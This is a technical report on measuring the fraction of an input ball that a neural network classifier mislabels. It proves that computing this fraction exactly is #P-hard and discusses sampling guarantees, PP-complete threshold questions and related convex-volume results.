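# Measuring how much of an input ball a classifier gets wrong: #P-hardness and the guarantees of Monte Carlo estimation

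## The failure fraction and five ways to ask for it

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, which engineers fit to labelled examples. A network that scores well on test images can still give one of them a different label after a change too small to notice. An altered input that gets a wrong label is an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust around an input if small alterations leave the label correct. Most work on robustness is about whether any adversarial example lies near a given input. One can also ask what share of the nearby inputs get a wrong label, which is called the failure fraction.

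"Near" needs a definition. Take a chosen example made of n numbers (for an image, its pixel values) and a distance r. The input ball is the set of all inputs within distance r of the example. An ℓp norm supplies the distance. Under the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length, the ball is round. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change to any single number, the ball is a cube. The failure region is the part of the ball on which the classifier gives a wrong label, and the failure fraction is

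p = (volume of the failure region) / (volume of the ball).

Equivalently, p is the probability that a uniformly random point of the ball gets a wrong label. (This p is unrelated to the one in "ℓp", which names the norm.) The dimension, n, is 784 for a 28 × 28 pixel grey image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 pixel colour image.

When n = 2, we can draw the ball and the region where the classifier is wrong. Let the example be the point (0, 0), with the ℓ∞ norm and r = 1, so that the ball is a square running from −1 to 1 on both axes. Suppose the classifier is wrong exactly where x₁ + x₂ exceeds about 1.99717. This region is a triangle in the top right corner. If the square is drawn one metre wide, the triangle covers one square millimetre, so p = 0.000001.

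A ReLU network can produce this failure region with a single unit. The unit computes the weighted sum t = x₁ + x₂ − 1.99717 and then applies max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The network gives the wrong label whenever the result is positive. Larger ReLU networks repeat these two steps in layers. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small network in which the input (1, 0) gives the weighted sums 5 and −1, the ReLU step turns these into 5 and 0, and a last weighted sum gives −5. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, which means that the network divides the ball into flat-sided pieces and acts as a plain weighted sum on each. A network with many units can make very many pieces.

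### Whether there is a failure, and how much failure there is

The usual robustness question is whether any failure exists, so the answer for the square with its missing corner is "not robust". The small network of Marzari and colleagues gets the same answer. They require its output never to be negative, but on a grid of 10,201 inputs it is negative at 8,951, or 87.7%. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish that network from the one with the square millimetre of failures.

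Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, raised this as one of two objections to the yes-or-no question. Their other objection was that proving that no failure exists can take a great deal of computation, and the proof methods of the time could not handle networks as large as many of those in use. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, added that the answer is nearly always that a failure exists. They cite a result for a well-trained image network on the ImageNet photographs, where more than 90% of the balls contained a failure even though no pixel changed by more than 2/255 of its range. They note that a raindrop on the camera often changes the input more than that.

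So several groups want the failure fraction itself. Marzari and colleagues would use it to rank models that all fail somewhere, to steer training, and to estimate how often a system will act unsafely. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a public leaderboard of 229 trained models, scored partly on how often their predictions survive random perturbation. For Webb and colleagues, the typical user is a car manufacturer whose object classifier will almost certainly never be free of error. The manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it, and needs to show that the risk is below some acceptable limit. Huang and colleagues let such a user ignore harmless mistakes, such as labelling a car as a truck, since the vehicle will avoid it either way. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) discusses how such evidence could be used in a safety argument for a complete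 system.

All these uses assume that the disturbance is random, not chosen by an attacker who searches for the small region where the classifier fails. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) lists background noise, sensor vibration and unsophisticated random attacks as typical causes, and treats its measure as a complement to worst-case robustness, not a replacement.

The literature has no settled name for p. Marzari and colleagues call it the "violation rate", and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it the "probabilistic vulnerability", while "probabilistic robustness" usually means 1 − p. Webb and colleagues define the quantity more generally, as an integral over any input distribution the user chooses. The uniform distribution on a ball is the special case that gives a ratio of volumes. Another distribution can give a quite different number for the same network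 and ball.

### Five requests

Someone who asks for p may want any of five things. The table lists each one with the answers that would count as correct if p were 0.000001. The tolerances and the limit are arbitrary examples.

| Request | Correct answers when p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|
| The exact value of p | 0.000001 only |
| p within an additive error of 0.01 | any number from 0 to 0.010001 |
| p within a relative error of 0.1 | any number from 0.0000009 to 0.0000011 |
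| Is p below the limit 0.001? (the threshold question) | yes |
| Is p zero? | no |

An additive guarantee allows an error of up to ε on either side of p, whatever the size of p. In the table, this makes 0 a correct answer, which someone could give without running the classifier. The guarantee would rule out a p of 0.3, but it doesn't show how small p is when p is far below ε.

An estimate with relative error at most ε lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 + ε)p, so the permitted range shrinks along with p. Ranking very safe models requires this guarantee. If one model has p = 0.000001 and another has p = 0.00001, estimates with a relative error of 0.1 put them in the right order, but estimates with an additive error of 0.01 may not. A relative error below 1 also rules out an estimate of 0 when p is positive, so a method that guarantees it also determines whether p is zero. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic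 Explanations* (2023) makes the same distinction for a related quantity, the chance that a classifier keeps its label when some input features are fixed and the rest vary. There, sampling gives an additive bound and approximate counting gives a multiplicative one, which the paper ranks as stronger.

The threshold question gets harder as the gap between p and the limit shrinks. A rough estimate of p is enough for a limit of 0.001, but p must be known almost exactly for a limit of 0.0000010001. Exact answers to a series of threshold questions can determine p exactly, because each answer can halve the range in which p may lie. On the grid of 10,201 inputs, fourteen such questions would determine the number of failures.

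Asking whether p is zero is almost the same as asking the usual robustness question, and Webb and colleagues treat the two as the same. They can differ because a failure region could be a single point or a line, which has no volume. For networks whose scores vary continuously, such as ReLU networks, Huang and colleagues prove a lemma that rules this out except when labels tie exactly. If a wrong label scores strictly highest at some point, it also scores highest throughout a neighbourhood of that point, and a neighbourhood has volume.

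Answers also differ in how certain they are. A sound bound is a lower or upper limit on p that holds with certainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network behaves safely. A statement based on random draws instead has a confidence level 1 − δ, the probability over the draws that the statement is correct.

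The simplest method of that kind, plain Monte Carlo, draws N points independently and uniformly from the ball, runs the classifier on each, and reports the fraction it mislabels. If p = 0.000001 and N = 10,000, about 99 in 100 such estimates will be 0. An estimate of 0 is correct within an additive error of 0.01, but its relative error is 100%, and it does not prove that p is zero. Webb and colleagues rejected plain Monte Carlo for most practical problems because failures are typically rare, which makes the number of draws needed impractical. They instead used a rare-event method, which steers the draws towards failures and corrects for the steering.

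### What "hard" means

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem by how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the input, taking the worst input of each size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the usual convention that a problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the steps grow like a fixed power of the size, and intractable if the steps grow exponentially. Even at an ordinary size such as n = 784, n² is about 615,000, while 2ⁿ has 237 digits.

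NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. For example, setting a to true satisfies "(a or b) and (a or c)", which is quick to check. All known methods for deciding satisfiability take time that grows exponentially with the formula's length in the worst case. Most theorists believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time method exists (P ≠ NP).

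#P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many certificates there are. For satisfiability the counting problem is #SAT. The formula above has eight possible assignments. The four with a true all satisfy it, and with a false only the one with b and c both true does, so the count is five. Counting is at least as hard as finding, because a count shows at once whether it is zero. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

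The class PP stands between these. It contains the yes-or-no questions of whether more than half of the candidates work. In the example, five out of eight work, so the answer is yes. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe PP problems as finding the most significant binary digit of a count. They also state that polynomial-time algorithms exist for all of PP exactly when they exist for all of #P, even though finding one digit may look much easier than finding the whole count.

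Theorists prove hardness by reduction, which translates one problem into another. Suppose we can turn any formula, in polynomial time, into a ReLU network and a ball such that we can easily compute the number of satisfying assignments from the failure fraction. Then a fast method for computing exact failure fractions would also give a fast method for #SAT, and so for everything in #P. Hardness proofs for neural networks use this approach. They apply to the worst networks of a given size, including those built by the reduction, so the failure fraction of a particular trained network may be much easier to compute.

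### The claim and its apparent contradiction

Huang and colleagues call a network ε-weakened robust when p is below a limit ε that the user chooses. They use ε for this limit, not for an error. They acknowledge that it would be better to compute the volume of the correctly classified part of the ball, which is equivalent to knowing p. They don't attempt this because computing the volume is #P-hard and "even the Monte Carlo approximation is exponential in the dimensionality", in the worst case and for a fixed error bound. Instead, they ask whether p is below ε. They describe this problem as computationally easier and prove that it is PP-complete, meaning that it belongs to PP and is at least as hard as any other problem in PP.

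Given the equivalence in Arora and Barak, the problem cannot be much "easier" if one wants exact answers. The algorithm that follows in the same paper, which the group later presented at ISSTA (2022), a software-testing conference, is more puzzling. It draws N uniform points from the ball, runs the network on each, and compares the share of correct labels with a cutoff. The user sets the probability of each kind of wrong verdict (0.001 in the experiments). The formula for N contains those two probabilities, the limit and a safety margin below the limit, but not n. In practice N is some tens of thousands. Since drawing a point and running the network both take polynomial time, Huang and colleagues conclude that the whole procedure takes time polynomial in the dimension and the size of the network. On images with 150,528 input numbers and a limit of 0.01, it took a few seconds per ball.

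This procedure is plain Monte Carlo with a cutoff at the end, and the draws that decide the threshold question also give an estimate of p. The number of draws does not depend on the dimension, even though the paper describes Monte Carlo approximation as exponential in the dimension.

The reference cited for the claim, Simonovits's *How to compute the volume in high dimension?* (2003), does not obviously support it. According to its abstract, deterministic algorithms need exponential time, but randomised ones need only polynomial time. The survey also concerns convex bodies, and a failure region need not be convex. Huang and colleagues also do not specify whether their fixed error bound is additive or relative. When p is 0.000001, an answer of 0 can be correct under an additive bound but is always wrong under a relative bound smaller than 1.

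## Proofs that the exact fraction is #P-hard for neural networks

Computing the exact volume is #P-hard for ReLU networks, as Huang and colleagues state. The survey they cite is on convex bodies and doesn't establish this, but a short direct reduction from #SAT does. The proof below is this report's own, though all its parts are standard. It applies to the continuous ball, whereas the published proofs count points in a discrete set of inputs.

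### From a formula to a network

A formula with n true/false variables has 2ⁿ assignments. Counting the assignments that make it true is #P-complete even if the formula joins clauses by "and" and each clause joins literals (variables or their negations) by "or", so a hardness proof can consider only formulas of this form.

We take a ball in n dimensions, centred at the origin, with any radius r. The sign of each coordinate represents one variable, with xᵢ > 0 meaning true and xᵢ < 0 meaning false. The points with a coordinate of exactly 0 have zero total volume, so they don't affect p. We then build a function g(x) from the formula in three steps.

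1. Replace variable i by the number xᵢ, and its negation by −xᵢ. The number is positive exactly when the literal is true.
2. Replace each clause by the maximum of its literals. A maximum is positive exactly when at least one entry is positive, so this number is positive exactly when the clause is true.
3. Replace the formula by the minimum of its clauses. A minimum is positive exactly when every entry is positive, so g(x) > 0 exactly when the signs of x satisfy the whole formula.

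Let the classifier give the wrong label where g(x) > 0 and the right label everywhere else.

A ReLU network can compute g without any approximation error, because

max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) and min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

If b is the larger number, the first formula gives a + (b − a) = b, and otherwise it gives a + 0 = a. The second works the same way. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, build their networks from the same two identities. The ReLU layer must also pass a through unchanged, which takes two more units, since a = max(0, a) − max(0, −a).

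A formula with L literals in total needs L − 1 of these maximum and minimum steps. If each layer combines the numbers in pairs, a clause of k literals takes about log₂ k layers, and combining the m clauses takes about log₂ m more. Each layer has at most 2L units. So the network is not much larger than the formula, and an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time.

It remains to find the volume. The n coordinate planes cut the ball into 2ⁿ pieces, called orthants, one for each pattern of signs. Flipping the sign of a coordinate leaves every ℓp norm unchanged, so it maps the ball onto itself and each orthant onto another of the same volume. All 2ⁿ orthants therefore have equal shares of the ball. Within an orthant the signs are constant, so the classifier is wrong either throughout it or nowhere in it. Hence

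p = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ.

Multiplying the fraction p by 2ⁿ gives the count, so computing p exactly is #P-hard. This holds for any radius and any ℓp norm.

### A formula with three variables

Take (a or b or c) and (not a or not b). The function is

g(x) = min( max(x₁, x₂, x₃), max(−x₁, −x₂) ).

| Signs of x₁, x₂, x₃ | a or b or c | not a or not b | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | true | false | right |
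| + + − | true | false | right |
| + − + | true | true | wrong |
| + − − | true | true | wrong |
| − + + | true | true | wrong |
| − + − | true | true | wrong |
| − − + | true | true | wrong |
| − − − | false | true | right |

Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so p = 5/8. For example, the ℓ∞ ball with r = 1 is a cube of volume 8. Its intersection with each orthant is a cube of volume 1, and five of these cubes make up the failure region.

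At the example point (0.5, −0.2, −0.9), a is true and b and c are false. The network computes the first clause in two steps. The maximum of 0.5 and −0.2 is 0.5 + max(0, −0.7) = 0.5, and the maximum of that and −0.9 is still 0.5. The second clause gives −0.5 + max(0, 0.7) = 0.2. The minimum of the two clauses is 0.5 − max(0, 0.3) = 0.2, which is positive, so the classifier is wrong at this point, in agreement with the table.

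The example at the centre of this ball has no clear label, since g = 0 at the origin. To fix this, with the ℓ∞ norm and r = 1, let the classifier be wrong only where g(x) > τ, with τ = 2⁻ⁿ/(4n). The origin then lies strictly inside the correctly classified region. Since g(x) always equals one of the numbers xᵢ or −xᵢ, the change affects only points with some coordinate within τ of 0. For each coordinate, such points make up a fraction τ of the cube, so p falls by at most nτ = 2⁻ⁿ/4. This lowers 2ⁿp by at most 1/4, so rounding it to the nearest whole number still gives the count.

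The proof applies to an estimate of p only if its error is below half of 2⁻ⁿ, which is small enough for rounding to recover the count. When n = 3, this limit is 1/16, and 400 random draws would nearly always achieve it. When n = 784, the limit has 236 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The proof therefore does not rule out estimating p within an additive error of 0.01. It does make relative-error estimates NP-hard, because such an estimate shows whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

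### Published proofs on discrete inputs

Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved an early result of this kind in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), while studying how hard it is to explain a classifier's decisions. In one of their problems, the user fixes some input features, lets the others be 0 or 1, and asks how many of the resulting inputs get the positive label. They prove that this count is #P-complete for ReLU networks, and even for a single weighted sum with a cutoff, but takes only polynomial time for decision trees. If the path to a leaf tests k of n free features, exactly 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs reach that leaf, and adding up these numbers over the positive leaves gives the count. The difficulty of counting therefore depends on the form of the classifier as well as the number of inputs.

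Marzari and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for failures, that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete. In this problem, we are given a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and we must count the inputs for which both conditions hold. To make the count finite, they assume that the inputs lie on a grid. They see no practical loss in this, since computers store numbers to a limited number of digits.

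The proof adapts one from 2017 by Katz and colleagues, who showed that deciding whether any failure exists is NP-complete. It lets each input be 0 or 1, for false or true, and turns a formula with three literals per clause into a network as follows:

- A negated variable becomes 1 − x.
- A clause becomes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals. If all three are 0, then y = 0. If one or more are 1, then y = 1.
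- The output is the sum of the clauses. It equals m, the number of clauses, exactly when all of them are true.

If an output of m counts as a violation, satisfying assignments and violating inputs correspond one-to-one, which makes the reduction parsimonious. An NP-hardness proof only needs a violation to exist whenever a satisfying assignment does. Marzari and colleagues point out that the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, so the one-to-one match is essential to the proof.

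The match holds for inputs of 0 and 1, but it fails on finer grids, which the paper treats as a simple extension. According to the proof, a violating input can only contain 0s and 1s. But if every input is ½, then every literal is ½, every clause has s = 1.5, and every clause unit gives 1 − max(0, −0.5) = 1. The output is then m for every formula, including those that no assignment satisfies.

The theorem holds despite this gap in the proof, because the construction from signs also works on finer grids. Suppose each coordinate can take an even number K of nonzero values, placed symmetrically around 0. Every orthant then contains (K/2)ⁿ grid points, so the number of failures is (K/2)ⁿ times the number of satisfying assignments.

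Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, constructs a network that avoids false solutions such as the all-½ input but is still unsuitable for measuring volume. On 0/1 inputs, it outputs the number of true clauses. On any other input, its output is at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach m only if the formula is satisfiable, which is all that Wurm's yes-or-no problems require.

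Applying Wurm's network to the single clause (a or b or c) on the cube from 0 to 1, with an output of 1 counted as a failure, shows why this isn't enough for p. Seven of the eight assignments satisfy the clause. The output is 1 on 5/6 of the eighth of the cube where all three coordinates round to true, and on half of each of the three eighths where two do. Where only one does, the output is 1 only on a face of the cube, which has no volume. So p = (5/6 + 3 × 1/2)/8 = 7/24, whereas the share of satisfying assignments is 7/8. To get the count from the volume, we need every satisfying assignment to contribute the same amount, which the equal orthants guarantee.

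### Complete on a grid, hard on a ball

A #P-complete problem is #P-hard and also belongs to #P, so it must count certificates that are short and quick to check. On a grid, the failing inputs are such certificates because each has a limited number of digits and can be checked by running the network once. Marzari and colleagues do not state this argument for membership in #P, but Bournez and colleagues give it for their own discrete set.

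The argument for membership in #P doesn't carry over to a continuous ball. A failure region with any volume contains infinitely many points, and most of them have coordinates with infinitely many digits. Functions in #P also take only whole-number values, while p can be irrational. For example, suppose the ball is a disk centered at the origin and the classifier is wrong where 0 < x₂ < 2x₁. A small ReLU network can produce this wedge, since the condition is equivalent to min(x₂, 2x₁ − x₂) > 0. The wedge's share of the disk is the irrational number arctan(2)/(2π), about 0.176. Computing p on a ball is therefore not #P-complete, but it is still #P-hard, so it is no easier than counting on a grid.

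Counting problems can be hard even for networks with a single input number. Bournez and colleagues study such networks with three units per layer and many layers. The input's base-4 digits encode a truth assignment, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4, means that a is true and b is false. The layers extract one digit at a time and compare it with the clauses. Bournez and colleagues prove that counting the encoded inputs at which such a network outputs zero is #P-complete. This count covers only 2ⁿ points between 0 and 1, one for each assignment to n variables. They leave open whether the result extends to the whole interval for networks this narrow.

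If the layers can be wider, the construction from signs does extend to the whole interval (this derivation is also the report's own). Let T be the function that doubles a number t up to ½ and gives 2 − 2t above it. On the interval from 0 to 1, T(t) = 2t − 4 max(0, t − ½), so a ReLU layer can compute it. Let variable 1 be true when x > ½, variable 2 when T(x) > ½, variable 3 when T(T(x)) > ½, and so on. T stretches each half of the interval evenly over the whole interval, so each new variable splits every existing piece into two equal parts. With n variables there are 2ⁿ pieces of length 2⁻ⁿ, one for each assignment. If x − ½, T(x) − ½ and so on replace x₁, x₂ and so on in g, the failure fraction is again the count divided by 2ⁿ, now with an interval as the ball. The exact failure fraction is therefore #P-hard in dimension one if the number of layers can grow.

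### Why the threshold question is almost as hard

Huang and colleagues state a theorem that deciding whether p is below ε is PP-complete, without restricting the inputs. The proof in their appendix covers only countable sets of inputs, such as grids.

To show that the question belongs to PP, they use a description of the class in terms of random algorithms. A yes-or-no question is in PP if some polynomial-time random algorithm answers it correctly with probability above ½, however small the advantage. Theirs begins by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it draws a random point of the ball and answers "yes" if the label is right, which has probability 1 − p. On tails, it ignores the network and answers "yes" with a probability ε′ very slightly below ε. Altogether,

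probability of "yes" = ½(1 − p) + ½ε′ = ½ + ½(ε′ − p).

This is below ½ whenever p ≥ ε. It is above ½ whenever p < ε, as long as ε′ is closer to ε than any possible value of p below ε. The advantage can be very small. With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, the probability of "yes" is about 0.5005.

To prove the hardness half, Huang and colleagues reduce from majority-SAT, which asks whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula and is PP-complete when clauses can have any length. They use the same clause units as Marzari and colleagues, so their proof also needs inputs of 0 and 1. The network gives the right label when the sum of the clauses exceeds m − ½, which means that all m clauses are true. With ε = ½, the condition p < ε means that more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. The sign construction gives the result for a continuous ball. Exchanging the two labels makes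 unsatisfying assignments the failures, so p < ½ again means that more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

Huang and colleagues add a switch variable to turn the condition "at least half" into "more than half". When the switch is off, the new formula agrees with the old one. When it is on, exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of the 2ⁿ assignments to the original variables satisfy the new formula. If K assignments satisfy the old formula, then K + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ assignments satisfy the new one, which is more than half exactly when K is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹.

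Binary search shows how little easier the threshold question is than finding p, if the answers must be exact. Suppose that a subroutine could answer any threshold question correctly in a single step (theorists call this an oracle). For a network built from a formula, p must be one of the 2ⁿ + 1 values 0, 1/2ⁿ, 2/2ⁿ, …, 1. Each answer can rule out about half of the remaining values, so n + 1 questions are enough. In the example with three variables, one could ask:

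- Is p below 4.5/8? No, so the count is 5, 6, 7 or 8.
- Is p below 6.5/8? Yes, so the count is 5 or 6.
- Is p below 5.5/8? Yes, so the count is 5.

With 784 variables the search takes at most 785 questions. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold question would therefore yield one for #SAT.

With the switch variable, the whole search can be done with ε fixed at ½. It therefore works even if Huang and colleagues allow only limits ε of a fixed length, such as 64-bit numbers, which cannot separate most of the 2⁷⁸⁴ + 1 possible values. Let t assignments, instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, satisfy the new formula when the switch is on. (The condition "the assignment, as a binary number, is less than t" has a short formula, which maxima and minima can express directly.) Then K + t assignments satisfy the new formula, which is more than half exactly when K > 2ⁿ − t. Changing t can therefore put the cutoff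 for K anywhere the search needs it.

These hardness results apply to exact answers, including cases where p is extremely close to the limit. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) trace the hardness to those cases in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They study classifiers with true/false inputs and ask whether fixing a given set of inputs keeps the label unchanged with at least a given probability. Checking this is PP-hard, but they note that sampling usually settles it in practice and fails only when the true probability can be arbitrarily close to the limit. Near the limit, a randomized algorithm's advantage over a coin toss can be as small as about 2⁻ⁿ, so finding its more frequent answer would take exponentially many runs.

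Wäldchen and colleagues therefore relax the question. The algorithm must answer correctly when the probability is at least δ or at most δ − γ, for a fixed gap γ, but it may give either answer in between. This lowers the complexity from PP to BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small, fixed probability of error.

The sampling procedure of Huang and colleagues also answers a relaxed question. With a limit of 0.01, their analysis of wrongful rejections covers only networks with p of at most 0.005. A network with p = 0.007 meets the limit, but the procedure may reject it. The PP-completeness theorem concerns the question without this gap between 0.005 and 0.01, so the procedure's speed does not contradict it.

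### Constructed networks and trained networks

For any single network and ball, p is a fixed number, and some very short program prints it or its formula. Hardness applies to the class of ReLU networks as a whole, and the proofs construct unusual members of that class. Their weights encode a logical formula, and nobody would get them by training a network on photographs. Wurm notes, about a different hard problem, that a complete problem can still have easy instances.

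Some instances are easy. If a proof tool establishes that a ball contains no failure, p is exactly 0. Networks with one layer of N units and a small, fixed number n of inputs are also manageable, because the units divide the ball into flat-sided pieces whose number grows only like Nⁿ. If the ball is a cube, an algorithm can then compute the failing volume piece by piece. Neither case helps much with a large image classifier that has a few failures.

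Deciding whether a failure exists can remain hard even without exactly tuned weights, which the randomness of training might disrupt. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers an adversary who chooses a network, after which every weight receives independent Gaussian noise. Soltanalian proves that no error-free method can have polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The result holds for a fixed noise level of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), original weights between −1 and 1, and only one layer of ReLU units.

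In each formula the proof uses, either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. It is NP-hard to tell the two kinds apart. The largest output of Soltanalian's network is at least m/60 above the safety threshold for the first kind and at least m/60 below it for the second. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is usually smaller than this margin. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.0004 because every formula in the proof has at least 64 clauses.

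Computing the exact failure fraction p for these noisy networks is at least as hard as deciding whether a failure exists. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously, so any failure here has positive volume, and the exact value of p would show whether there is one. This argument relies on the hardness of NP, not of #P. Noise in the weights of the sign construction would shift the boundaries between orthants, so p would no longer give the exact count.

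Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorem still lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added, and training is a different process from adding noise to a formula. A proof that trained networks are easy would have to identify a property that training reliably produces, that the constructed networks lack, and that an algorithm can exploit. Experiments are weaker evidence because they test particular algorithms. For instance, the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues ran out of time on small networks with five inputs, but a better counter might succeed on them.

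## Evidence from convex geometry: when volume is hard to compute but easy to approximate

The hardness proofs above use networks with several layers, but if the ball is a cube, computing the exact failure fraction is already #P-hard for a classifier that compares one weighted sum with a cutoff. The failure region of such a classifier is the part of the cube on one side of a flat cut, like the corner triangle with p = 0.000001. This region is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Random sampling can approximate the volume of a convex region within any chosen relative error in polynomial time, so it can approximate this failure fraction efficiently even though computing it exactly is #P-hard.

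### One linear cut through a cube

Shifting and rescaling turns any ℓ∞ ball into the unit cube, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and leaves p unchanged. Take weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them 0, and a limit z. Let V be the volume of the part of the cube where w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ z. Marichal and Mossinghoff (2008), in *Slices, Slabs, and Sections of the Unit Hypercube*, give the formula

V = (1 / (n! w₁w₂⋯wₙ)) × Σ (−1)ᵏ max(0, z − s)ⁿ.

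The sum has one term for each of the cube's 2ⁿ corners. For each corner, k is the number of coordinates equal to 1, and s is the weighted sum of its coordinates. Marichal and Mossinghoff trace the general formula to a 1979 note by Barrow and Smith. Pólya had already solved a special case, the slab between two parallel cuts, in his 1912 dissertation.

The proof is easiest to follow when all the weights are positive. If the coordinates had no upper limit, the region would be a simplex (a triangle when n = 2, a tetrahedron when n = 3) with volume zⁿ/(n! w₁⋯wₙ). This simplex can include points outside the cube, which have some coordinate above 1. The part with x₁ above 1 is a smaller simplex of the same shape, with z − w₁ in place of z. We subtract its volume and do the same for each other coordinate. This subtracts the points with two coordinates above 1 twice, so we add them back once, and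 so on, following the method called inclusion-exclusion.

For example, take the part of the unit square where x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2.

| Corner | Weighted sum s | Term |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +2² = 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1² = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 |

The terms add up to 3, and n! w₁w₂ = 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so the area is 3/4. This matches a drawing, where the full triangle has area 1 and a tip of area 1/4 sticks out of the square on the right.

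For 784 inputs the formula has 2⁷⁸⁴ terms, but that doesn't prove the problem is hard, since a shorter formula might exist. In *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, Dyer and Frieze (1988) proved that computing the volume of a flat-sided body is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, a standard #P-hard problem. Ando and Tsuchiya, in *n次元正軸体を半空間で切り取った際の体積* ("The volume of an n-dimensional cross-polytope cut by a half-space"), credit Dyer and Frieze with proving that the volume of a cube with a single cut is hard to compute. They credit Khachiyan with the same result for its geometric dual, a body whose corners correspond to the faces of the cut cube. Khachiyan's note (1989) is titled *The problem of calculating the volume of a polyhedron is enumerably hard*.

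The hardness of a single cut follows from the formula. Counting the subsets of n positive whole numbers that have a total of at most b is #P-complete. If the numbers are the weights, each subset corresponds to a corner of the cube, and the subset's total is s.

As z varies between b and b + 1, the same terms of the formula stay nonzero, because no corner has a total strictly between these two whole numbers. V is therefore a polynomial in z on this interval. Its zⁿ coefficient, multiplied by n! w₁⋯wₙ, equals the number of even-sized subsets with a total of at most b minus the number of odd-sized subsets with a total of at most b. Computing V at n + 1 values of z in this interval determines the polynomial, and therefore this difference.

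To count the subsets without the minus signs, we add a number M to every weight, where M is larger than both b and the sum of the original weights. A subset with more members then always has a larger total. If z lies between kM + b and kM + b + 1, the contributing subsets are those with fewer than k members and those with exactly k members whose original total is at most b. The number of smaller subsets of each size is a binomial coefficient, so we can subtract their contribution to find the number of contributing subsets with exactly k members. Summing these numbers over every k gives the full count, using only (n + 1)² volumes.

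Suppose the numbers are 1 and 2, and we want to know how many are at most 1. With M = 4, the weights become 5 and 6, and z runs from 5 to 6. The formula gives V = (z² − (z − 5)²)/60 = (10z − 25)/60. The z² terms cancel, so equally many even-sized and odd-sized subsets contribute. The only even-sized one is the empty set, so there is one odd-sized subset, and exactly one of the numbers is at most 1.

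This proof needs weights with many digits. If every weight is a whole number from 1 to 127, then 784 inputs produce at most 99,569 different totals. An algorithm can count the subsets with each total and size by going through the weights one at a time, and then evaluate the formula in polynomial time. The sign construction for deeper networks uses only weights of 1 and −1, so a hardness proof doesn't need long weights if the network has several layers.

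### The same cut through other balls

A single cut is much easier to handle when the ball is round. A round ball looks the same from every direction, so the volume that a flat cut removes depends only on the cut's distance from the centre. If the ball has radius 1 and the distance is t, the share on the far side of the cut is

∫ₜ¹ (1 − u²)^((n−1)/2) du / ∫₋₁¹ (1 − u²)^((n−1)/2) du.

In three dimensions this equals (1 − t)²(2 + t)/4, so a cut halfway from the centre to the surface removes 5/32 of the ball. In any dimension, the n weights affect the answer only through t, and a computer can quickly evaluate the two integrals to any accuracy. With 784 inputs, a cut a tenth of the radius from the centre removes about 0.25% of the ball. *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* (Lovász and Simonovits, 1993) uses a simple upper limit on this share, which falls at least as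 fast as (1 − t²)^((n+1)/2) once t exceeds 1/√n.

The ℓ1 ball, or cross-polytope, has flat sides like the cube, but it has 2ⁿ of them. Ando and Tsuchiya still compute the volume left after a single cut in time proportional to n⁶. So the difficulty of computing p exactly depends on the norm for a classifier with one weighted sum, but not for deeper networks, because the sign construction works in every ℓp ball.

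### Bodies known only through queries

Volume algorithms often access a convex body only through a membership oracle, a black box that returns whether a point chosen by the algorithm lies in the body. A classifier can serve as a membership oracle for its own failure region, since running it on a point whose correct label we know shows whether the point is a failure.

Bollobás (1997) explains in *Volume Estimates and Rapid Mixing* that queries alone can't bound the body's volume, because after any finite number of them the body could still lie somewhere the algorithm hasn't looked. The algorithm therefore also receives two balls, one inside the body and one around it.

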